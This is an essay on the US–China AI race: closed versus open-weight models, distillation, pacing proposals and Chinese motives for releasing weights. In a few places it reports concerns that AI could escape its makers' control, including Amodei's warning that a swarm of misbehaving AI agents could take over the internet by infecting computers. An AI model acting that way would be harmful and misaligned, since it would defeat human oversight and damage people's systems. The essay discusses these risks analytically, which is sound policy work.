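# US frontier AI labs and Chinese open-weight developers: is it a zero-sum race?

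## What open-weight models are and what a zero-sum race would mean

American and Chinese companies make most of the world's strongest AI language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States keep their best models on servers they control and charge for access, while DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai in China let anyone download many of theirs for free. The Chinese models are some months behind the American ones and much cheaper to use. Politicians, journalists and the companies themselves often call this a race between the two countries, and many of them assume that only one side can win. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the two sides are competing for.

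### Closed models, open weights and open source

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model predicts text well, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains.

Customers can use a closed model only through a service its owner controls, either by typing into an app or by having their software send requests to the owner's servers. The owner does not release the model's weights, which are the parameters learned in training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the data and training code secret.

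Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones don't fit in an ordinary computer's memory. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most users of a model this size pay a hosting company to run it for them. On the day K3's weights were released, seven hosts were already selling access through OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Unlike customers of a closed model, K3's customers can change hosts or alter the model without asking the company that trained it.

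Developers of open-weight models disclose less than open source requires, though people use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks a developer to supply the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and modify the system. The engineer Stephen Pimentel, writing in The Blaze (2026), compares open source to a published cookbook and open weights to a frozen dinner with the ingredients printed on the box. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight rather than open-source. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) uses "open-source" in its title but explains that in AI the term mainly means open weights. Some projects do publish everything, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2, but Pimentel puts OLMo near the bottom of the capability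 rankings.

### How each side earns its money

AI companies measure and price the use of their models in tokens, small units of text that are often a word or part of one. OpenAI charges $8 for every million tokens that its GPT-6.2 Astra model reads and $40 for every million it writes. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 ahead of a stock market listing. It sells subscriptions, but most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

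Those costs are why the weights stay private. If any hosting company could run Anthropic's model Claude, Anthropic would have to match the prices of companies that had paid nothing to train it.

The Chinese developers accept that risk, and each manages it differently. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, gives the fullest account. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, and its free Qwen models bring in customers who then rent its computers. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funded it, and has also installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University with money from large technology companies and the state, and it sells a subscription for programmers. Moonshot, whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, sells both subscriptions and pay-per-token access.

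Moonshot has also started to charge some of the companies that host its models. Willison found that, under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay in a newsletter on open models, says Chinese companies gave their weights away for practical reasons. They were unknown and needed users, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco. A shortage of chips is another reason. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer draw on computing power that other people have bought. Moonshot's experience fits this explanation well, since within days of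 launching K3 it had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of capacity to serve them.

None of these strategies guarantees a profit. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues judged the strategies' long-term viability uncertain. Investors are still covering much of the cost. Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with Tencent's backing.

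The strongest American models tend to be closed and the strongest Chinese ones open, but there are exceptions on both sides, and companies can change their approach. In the US, Meta did much to popularise open weights with its Llama models in 2023, and OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models while keeping their best ones closed. In China, Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

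### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Its performance at low cost alarmed investors, and the chip maker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any other company in US stock market history. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that persuaded many Americans in 1957 that they had fallen behind.

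DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and China's premier invited its founder to a high-level meeting only after its previous model had drawn wide attention. The lasting comparison to Sputnik, a government project, therefore assumes more state involvement than there seems to have been.

R1 also made the term "distillation" familiar. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families to imitate its reasoning, which gave users similar models that cost less to run. The dispute is over distillation without permission, which American labs accuse Chinese developers of doing with American models.

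Other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek in releasing open-weight models. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025. By September, Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The trend was clear, although downloads are a rough measure because nobody can see what happens to a model afterwards.

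The releases of summer 2026 shifted the argument about open-weight models from their popularity to their quality. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, under a licence with almost no restrictions. In *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, Willison (2026) reported that it led all open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

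It held that position for about a month. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, and it came third on the same index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the week of the announcement, China's president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that AI needed "open source, collaboration and sharing". *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, more bluntly contrasted Chinese openness with a Western "oligopoly" in which a few companies and nations monopolise AI's benefits.

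American labs have since released newer models. At the start of December 2026, their leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank first and second on the index according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 models rank behind them. The strongest downloadable Chinese model is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first among open-weight models in October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that its weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November. It may not stay first for long. On 3 December another Chinese company, MiniMax, launched M4 and said it planned to publish those weights too, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*.

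### What "zero-sum" means

A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose two bakers share a town that always buys exactly 100 loaves a day, at a dollar each, and each baker sells 50. If one baker starts selling 60, that baker's daily sales rise to $60 and the other's fall to $40.

If the town grows until it buys 200 loaves, and the first baker sells 80 and the second 120, the first baker's market share falls from 50% to 40%, but that baker takes in $80 instead of $50. Market share is zero-sum because shares always add up to 100%, but revenue isn't zero-sum if the market is growing. Many arguments about Chinese and American AI conflate the two.

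A contest is winner-take-all when a small lead brings nearly the whole prize, so being a little behind is almost as bad as being far behind. An example is a town where everybody buys from one baker because that baker's bread is slightly better. This can happen whether or not the town is growing, because "winner-take-all" describes only how the prize is divided.

In the town of 100 loaves, one baker cuts the price from a dollar to 80 cents and draws 90 of the 100 sales. That baker now makes $72 and the rival makes $10, so the rival cuts too. Each then sells 50 loaves at 80 cents and makes $40. Both were better off at the old price, but neither can go back to it alone, since a baker who charged a dollar again would sell only ten loaves. This is a race to the bottom, a competition in which each side cuts safety, or price, because it expects its rivals to. For the bakers it is also negative-sum,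 meaning it leaves the sides worse off in total than if they had held back. They now make $80 between them instead of $100.

But the customers have kept the missing $20, so the town as a whole has lost nothing. The result is much worse if, instead of cutting prices, each baker stops checking the flour for mould in order to open an hour before the other. Both now open early, neither gains a customer, and everyone eats riskier bread. People call both cases a "race to the bottom", and in AI the phrase covers both falling prices and hurried safety testing. Lower token prices benefit buyers, but it is hard to name anyone who gains when two rivals skip the same tests.

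### Which prize?

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that this is partly because talk of an "AI race" confuses the capability of the best models with other things that people want or fear. The race has at least four prizes, and competition works differently for each.

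Military power comes closest to being zero-sum. An army's strength matters mainly in relation to its opponent's, so when one side improves, the other becomes less secure. Military competition would also be winner-take-all if a modest lead in AI could grow into a decisive advantage, one large enough for a country to impose its will on the others. The claim that it could is a prediction about technology and war, and needs its own argument. Even in military competition, both countries can lose if they fight or if a weapon fails.

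The market for customers does not look fixed in size. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while cheap Chinese models were also spreading. It is also hard to divide revenue between countries. A business that switches from Claude to Kimi K3 may rent K3 from an American host, and Chan expected the American data company Databricks to offer it. The business's spending then moves from one American company to another, though Moonshot may receive a fee.

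Influence over other countries is partly zero-sum. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for its main language model, so that project is not building on an American one. But a country can use both, and downloaded weights give the country that made them less leverage than a service it could switch off. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that much of the dependence returns if a foreign company also runs the cloud that hosts the open model.

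Safety is the area where the two sides can most easily gain or lose together. A criminal could use an American or a Chinese model to attack hospitals in either country, and both sides can benefit from a better method for testing models, whichever side develops it.

The same contest can be nearly zero-sum for generals, positive-sum for shareholders and negative-sum for the public, and commentators disagree mostly because they are considering different groups. Some hold that the country with the best AI wins, because a lead in capability will bring military and economic power that the loser cannot win back. Others think American labs are losing ground through overconfidence, as customers find that free Chinese models are good enough for most work. A third camp argues that racing makes both countries less safe, whoever is ahead, because each side cuts corners for fear of the other. Still others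 deny that there is a single race, and say that the companies that talk about one most profit from it.

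## The view that the country with the best AI wins

US President Donald Trump is the best-known person to hold this view. On 13 September 2026, a reporter at his golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported his reply that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". In July he had been slightly less certain, saying that whoever won the race was "probably going to win", according to Asia Times.

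The reporter asked because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown the day before, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had publicly agreed. Trump was explaining why he would refuse. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* adds that he thought winning would itself help deal with AI's risks.

"There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He said even missile defences like Israel's Iron Dome would not matter then. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes his conclusion: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

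David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar" who still advises Trump on technology, said in June 2026 that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against having a regulator approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. When Kimi K3 came out in July and took first place in one ranking of AI models, Sacks warned that the United States was in danger of losing, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported.

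None of these remarks explains how having a better AI model leads to winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an early attempt to explain it in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his long 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, in a short and dangerous burst of progress. According to a reading guide from Aalborg University, he argues that superintelligence would give whoever led in it a decisive military advantage comparable to that of nuclear weapons. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with more advanced weapons routed Iraq's large army in a ground war of about four days.

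### How a small lead could become decisive

The argument begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do much of the work of building their successors and each new model speeds up the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that this has started across the industry and that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. The acceleration can last only if AI relieves whatever is holding research back. For example, a lab short of chips for its experiments gains little from having ten times as many ideas to test.

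Then the lead has to grow. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of a Chinese one and both have been working at the same speed. The American lab then trains a model that doubles the speed of its research. Over the next six months, it does work that would previously have taken a year, while the Chinese lab does six months' worth. The American lab's lead is now twelve months of work at the old speed.

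But if the Chinese lab now trains a similar model, its research doubles in speed too, and it will need only six months to reach the American lab's present position, which leaves it as far behind in time as before. So recursive self-improvement widens the gap in what the two sides' models can do, but it lengthens the lead in time only if the follower speeds up less than the leader did. That could well happen, because the leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, according to an estimate from the think tank IFP cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

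The leader also has to turn better models into power over its rivals. Cyberattack is the quickest way, because software needs no factory. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely. He was warning about an accident, but a government able to direct such a swarm would have a formidable weapon. Drones and other hardware would take longer, and economic power longer still. The official claim about economic power is fairly modest. Trump's AI Action Plan, as American Global Strategies (2026) quotes it, says that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", which could be large without being decisive.

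Finally, the leader has six months in the example to achieve something its rivals can't undo once they catch up. It would have to disable the other side's AI projects or gain enough of a military advantage that the other side gives way, and against China it would have to do this without provoking a nuclear attack. It would also have to be willing to act, because a lead it didn't use would gain it very little.

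Each part of the argument can be true while the next is false. There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and growing evidence that it can carry out serious cyberattacks. There is much less evidence that a few months would be long enough to subdue a nuclear-armed country, and the conclusion that "nothing else would matter" depends on that claim.

### Amodei's version: the lead limits the slowdown

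Amodei accepts much of this view. He wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, for two reasons quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). The first is that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, which American companies are working to prevent. The second is that if they avoided this, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

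Yet Amodei wants American labs to slow down, because he thinks AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up. Under what he calls "pacing", labs would keep training models but take the time to make them safe and let outsiders check the results. He says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slow down more, he argues in a passage Qian quotes, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. It follows that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible.

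Suppose an American lab is on track to reach some level of capability in January 2028 and a Chinese lab is on track to reach it in July. If the American lab slows down and gets there in April, it is still three months ahead, but if it slows down enough to get there in October, it is three months behind.

This calculation assumes that the Chinese date is fixed, but ChinaTalk gives good reasons to doubt that. Chinese labs save time and money by training on American models' outputs, buying the same training data once it is cheaper, and reusing methods that American labs have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. When the American lab slows down, the Chinese lab has less to learn from. In the extreme case, with nothing to learn from, it would arrive about 13 months after the original American date,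 in February 2029.

| American slowdown | American lab arrives | Lead if the Chinese lab arrives in July 2028 regardless | Lead if the Chinese lab has nothing to follow and arrives in February 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2028 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | April 2028 | 3 months | 10 months |
| 9 months | October 2028 | China leads by 3 months | 4 months |

The truth is somewhere between the last two columns, since Chinese labs could still learn from the models that American labs have already released. The effect also depends on how American labs slow down. ChinaTalk expects limits on their computing power to shrink the lead but not eliminate it. If the labs instead kept developing at full speed but delayed releasing their models, China would have less to copy and the true gap might even widen, though AI would advance as fast as ever.

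In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would itself push the frontier much further. A Chinese lab that caught up would have to make further advances without a leader to follow.

So far Amodei has given up little of the lead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help build its successor. If each 90-day wait delayed progress by its full length and China didn't slow down, one would use up half of a six-month lead and two would use up all of it.

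In the September essay, Amodei says that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By his own rule, a lead of six or seven months is too short to allow that delay. This may be why Anthropic wants a longer lead. In a 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic says the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they enforced chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. Without such a lead, a slowdown of a year or more would require China to slow down too, and Amodei proposes seeking an agreement.

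The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two goals are compatible if the lead grows because China is held back, but they conflict if the United States widens it by using AI to speed up its own research, which Amodei wants to restrain.

The same article describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that suggests another difficulty. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake, which is what Amodei fears. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. There is also less room for agreement in the model as the winner's prize grows. If Beijing believes Trump and Bessent about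 the prize, it has more reason to race. The model's results depend on its assumptions, but they suggest that warning Beijing about the dangers of AI could do more for a slowdown than Amodei allows in his essay, which emphasizes chips.

Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He wrote that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he would support their decision to slow down, but that they should "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that "every month counts", since a voluntary delay loses as much time as one imposed by a regulator. Sacks could reply that if one company slows down, its American rivals carry on and the country keeps its lead, but this doesn't hold when the heads of the leading labs ask to slow down together, as several did that week.

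### Can rivals catch up, or strike back?

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to win by following closely, which some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in making chips. Until then, it accepts models that are a year or two behind and tries to deploy them sooner and more widely than America does, in factories, robots, drones and missile targeting. Under this plan, China would win with worse models if America were still using its better ones only to answer questions from data centres.

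The plan makes sense if AI improves steadily. If AI starts to improve itself very quickly, being a year behind could be fatal. Alexander thinks China's leaders are relaxed about the gap because they don't expect such rapid self-improvement, so the two governments may be making different bets about the technology. The speed-up that Amodei reports since the summer counts against the Chinese bet, though a speed-up of a few months is far from superintelligence.

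People who believe in a decisive advantage can reasonably argue that an American lab on the verge of superintelligence could stop Chinese fast followers from training on its best model's outputs by keeping the model to itself. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI already often hold back their most capable models for months. This secrecy would end distillation but not spying, and a spy who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. The leader would still have more computers to run it on, but the follower would have skipped years of research.

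Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one it had built with the help of spies in the American programme. That monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Superintelligence might turn out differently, because America had few bombs at first and did not want another war, but the example shows that a country with a superior weapon can still fail to get its way.

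A rival that expects to lose may also act before the leader is ready. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects. The larger and more lasting the expected American advantage, the stronger the reason to act early. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, recently told a conference that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit. Gao has no military command, but Chinese leaders who agree with Bessent that nothing would matter after losing would have to consider almost anything to avoid it.

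Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion about safety. He argued in Situational Awareness that the worst danger comes from a tight race, in which each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get there first. In his view, a "healthy lead" gives the leader room for mistakes and the standing to negotiate limits on the technology. This is a strong argument for preferring a large lead to a small one, if America already has it. But widening a small lead is dangerous, because a rival can see the gap growing and still has time to respond.

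### Ahead in what, and by how much?

Bauschard agrees that America can't stop while China continues, but complains that hardly anyone says what "leading" means. One country could have the best score on a mathematics benchmark while the other has better robots and more AI in its factories. Drones need minerals, engineers and supply chains as well as software. Bauschard suggests asking what an advantage would let one side do to the other, and whether it would survive the next model release. China would have a serious lead if it could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair, but not if it only moved up one place on a leaderboard.

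Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as a controllable weapon whenever he discusses China. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei's first reason for fearing a Chinese lead is that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI. The criticism does apply to Trump and Bessent, who talk as if the AI will certainly do what the winner wants.

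American officials have meant different things by winning. In 2025 the White House defined it largely as market share, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), and one of its advisers defended selling older American chips to China because the sales took revenue from Chinese chip makers. Someone who expected AI to bring a decisive military advantage within a few years would probably not sell a rival chips that helped it compete for that advantage. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz was concerned with values and predicted that the winning nation's values would "dominate AI".

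The finish line is also unclear. Building an atomic bomb before Hitler and landing on the moon were goals anyone could understand, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) pointed out, and the AI race has no such goal. Two congressmen, one of them the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it an "indefinite race" in June 2026, according to Senator Banks's office's *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026). A country can sensibly want to stay ahead in a contest that never ends, as navies and air forces do, but nobody wins such a contest, and a country that falls behind for a few months can recover. Bessent's claim holds only if there is a point after which recovery is impossible.

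Nobody can say how large a lead would be safe without knowing where that point is. Qian found no one in Washington with a figure and concludes that the working answer is "the larger, the better". Even Anthropic, which thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would be very useful, doesn't promise to be satisfied with it.

Qian thinks people who fear losing focus on whatever China seems to be good at. When they hear that China is months behind on capability, they reply that it has more engineers, electricity or data. Qian argues that these advantages are smaller than they look and would do little to help China overtake the United States if the United States slowed down. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra electricity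 can't make up for a lack of chips. Labs in both countries train largely on the same internet data, most of it Western.

This argument is persuasive about which country will have the most capable model, but less so about which will be more powerful. Alexander raises the possibility that a country that is good at putting AI into factories and weapons may not need the most capable model. A slowdown at the frontier could make this more likely by giving China time to put slightly worse models to use.

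Defenders of a large lead can also argue that if nobody knows how much is enough, and too little would be a disaster, it seems prudent to have more. But the same reasoning applies at six months, twelve and twenty-four, so a country that follows it would never slow down. The argument also considers only the danger of having too small a lead. Amodei thinks that AI could escape its makers' control within a year or so, and a country that keeps extending its lead for safety reaches that danger first.

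## The view that American labs are losing ground to free Chinese models

Trump, Bessent and Amodei disagree about whether to slow down, but all three expect whoever has the most capable AI to win. Other commentators think this is a mistake, and accuse the labs and the US government of hubris for staking everything on the smartest closed models and assuming customers would pay for them. They say Chinese companies have meanwhile won over developers with free models that are good enough for most work.

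In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) suggests that America's bet on leading through frontier models "could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative".

Phil Fersht, who runs the analyst firm HFS Research, is much more certain in CSQ's *Why the US is Currently Ceding the AI Arms Race to China*. He compares American labs to Apple and Chinese developers to Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones. He thinks the country whose models billions of people build on will win, even if the other country is first to build AI as capable as a person. He calls the American approach "narrow" but "not irrational".

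His comparison is less discouraging for American labs than he intends. Most phones run Android, yet Apple became one of the world's most valuable companies by selling a more expensive alternative. Google also profits from Android through its app store, but Alibaba has no similar control over people who download Qwen.

In *China has subverted the AI race*, the writer Geoffrey Cain (2026) argues that coming first may no longer be profitable. He recalls that Japan had to beat American companies at making memory chips before it could take their market, whereas a Chinese lab only has to follow soon afterwards with a model that is nearly as good, charge half as much and let customers keep a copy. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for instance, runs on 13 models, including Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb's chief executive cited quality, speed and price as the reasons for using Qwen.

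Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks America bet on the wrong technology. His *China has all but caught up* argues that language models never offered a "moat", a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from competitors. He had predicted a tie between the two countries, and he now wants America to stop trying to win and help build an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. He also thought Kimi K3 might prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from listing on the stock market, but Anthropic still published its accounts three months later.

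QOSHE's *China's AI Heist* (2026), an essay from Foreign Affairs, puts more of the blame on China. It warns that America could win at training models but lose at distributing them, because Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale. American start-ups can't do the same, since the big providers' terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) also complains of "theft", and if both are right, theft has hurt the labs more than overconfidence has.

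But those terms don't stop OpenAI or Google from distilling their own best models into free ones. If America lacks strong open models, one reason is that the companies best placed to make them have preferred to sell access. Copying also doesn't explain all of China's progress. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, argues that K3 came too close to the best American models to be the result of distillation alone.

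Fersht and Cain also disagree about American export controls on chips. Fersht says the controls backfired by forcing Chinese labs to build efficient models that suit customers with modest hardware. Cain, who supports the controls, says they worked and that China would probably be closer to the frontier without them. Cain has the better argument about the frontier, because Chinese labs publish many of their efficient methods and American labs can use them with far more computing power. Fersht's point holds for small models, but K3 is 1.56 terabytes, too large for his imagined developer in Lagos to run on a local machine.

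Of them, only Marcus gives up the idea that the race will have a winner. Fersht and the Foreign Affairs essay keep that idea but define winning as having the most widely used model rather than the best one.

### How free models could build a lasting lead

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) gives the fullest account of why wide use might matter so much. Luong wrote it for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It describes two feedback loops, one in software and one in factories.

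The software loop starts when a developer downloads a model such as Qwen, trains it further for a particular job and publishes the result. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made a small Qwen-based model that writes descriptions of videos, and in late 2025 this was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. Other people write software that makes Qwen run faster, or publish lessons on adapting it. The next developer has a reason to choose Qwen too, because more help is available for it than for its competitors. Chinese labs can also build on one another's releases, which saves them some of the cost of training from scratch.

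In September 2025, 63% of new modified models on Hugging Face were based on a Chinese model, according to the Stanford analysis reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Luong counted over 100,000 versions of Qwen by the end of that year, and *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) put the number above 200,000 by August 2026.

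It is less clear that popularity makes the next Qwen better. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* gives the usual theory that more users give a developer more data and feedback. But someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer sends its developer nothing, while a closed lab handles every request its customers make and can at least see what they want. Alibaba can study the modified versions that people publish, but most businesses have no reason to publish theirs. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gains from people believing in open models. Yet he said in August 2025 that releasing weights doesn't improve the underlying model, though it helps to find customers, according to Kotasthane and colleagues.

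Developers may also be less loyal than the loop requires. Meta's Llama had the tools, the tutorials and the largest following, and Qwen overtook it within about a year of serious competition. If developers could leave Llama that easily, they could leave Qwen for a better American or French model. Kotasthane and colleagues think customers would be locked in only if rewriting their software and retraining their modified models were expensive, and that this isn't the case yet.

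The factory loop could be harder to copy. A manufacturer installs a small model to inspect products, cameras on the production line collect images of defects, and engineers use those images to improve the model. Luong reports that AI inspection at one factory in Guangdong cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million renminbi (about $140,000) a year. A model like this needs neither the best chips nor frontier capability, so American export controls barely affect it. China also has more factories than any other country in which to repeat the process.

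But the images belong to the factory, and they help Alibaba or DeepSeek only if the factory shares them. Luong quotes a founder of Z.ai complaining in 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered". American manufacturers can download the same free models and collect their own data. China's advantage here comes mainly from its factories, and it would keep much of it even if its AI companies stopped publishing weights.

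### Why Chinese companies give models away

Statements by the founders of Chinese AI companies suggest that the decision to give models away was more improvised than it is often made out to be. People who accuse American labs of hubris often credit far-sighted Chinese planners with giving AI away while American companies chased profits.

In March 2024, while Moonshot's models were still closed, Yang told an interviewer that if he had a leading model, giving it away would very likely be irrational. He said "the laggards" might do that. Moonshot was behind, and by July 2025 it was publishing weights. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, also told an interviewer that Chinese companies share because they can't win with closed models.

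Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 too. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, its head of product, Li Zixuan, credits DeepSeek's R1 with leading the company to change its approach. R1 showed that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from paid access. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Li said. Releasing the weights also helped with trust, since many Americans who wouldn't send their data to a Chinese company's servers could download the model and keep their data off those servers.

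Reputation helps with hiring and fundraising as well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said contributing to it earned respect. He may be sincere, and DeepSeek's hedge fund backing makes open source easier to afford.

There is disagreement about how far the shortage of chips explains open release. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* adds that a lab with few chips struggles to serve its customers and train its next model at the same time.

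Kotasthane and colleagues reject scarce computing power as the main motive for releasing open models. Alibaba has more computing power than any other cloud company in China and releases the most models, while smaller companies with fewer chips have often tried to keep theirs closed. Some Chinese data centres also stand partly idle. These are good objections to scarcity as a complete explanation, but Alibaba has a cloud business to promote, so its behaviour is weak evidence about companies that don't. Moonshot also had to turn subscribers away after launching K3, and it could not use idle machines in a distant province to serve them.

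Alibaba's motive, selling cloud computing, is the easiest to understand. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that companies with only a model to sell struggle to make money from open source.

Chinese developers may also release free models to weaken their American competitors. A good model that anybody can host makes it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to charge high prices, which leaves them less to spend on the next generation. This strategy makes sense for Alibaba, which can earn money elsewhere, and for a government that wants American labs to have less money. It makes less sense for Moonshot, which sells access to its own models and is also hurt by low prices.

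The Chinese government encourages all this. It has promoted open-source AI since its national plan of 2017, and in August 2025 it made wide adoption the centre of its AI policy. Luong lists provinces that have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and Kotasthane and colleagues describe local vouchers worth 20 to 50% of the cost of cloud computing for training. Beijing also has a security motive. Cheung and Wang point out that once ministries and the army have the weights, they can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

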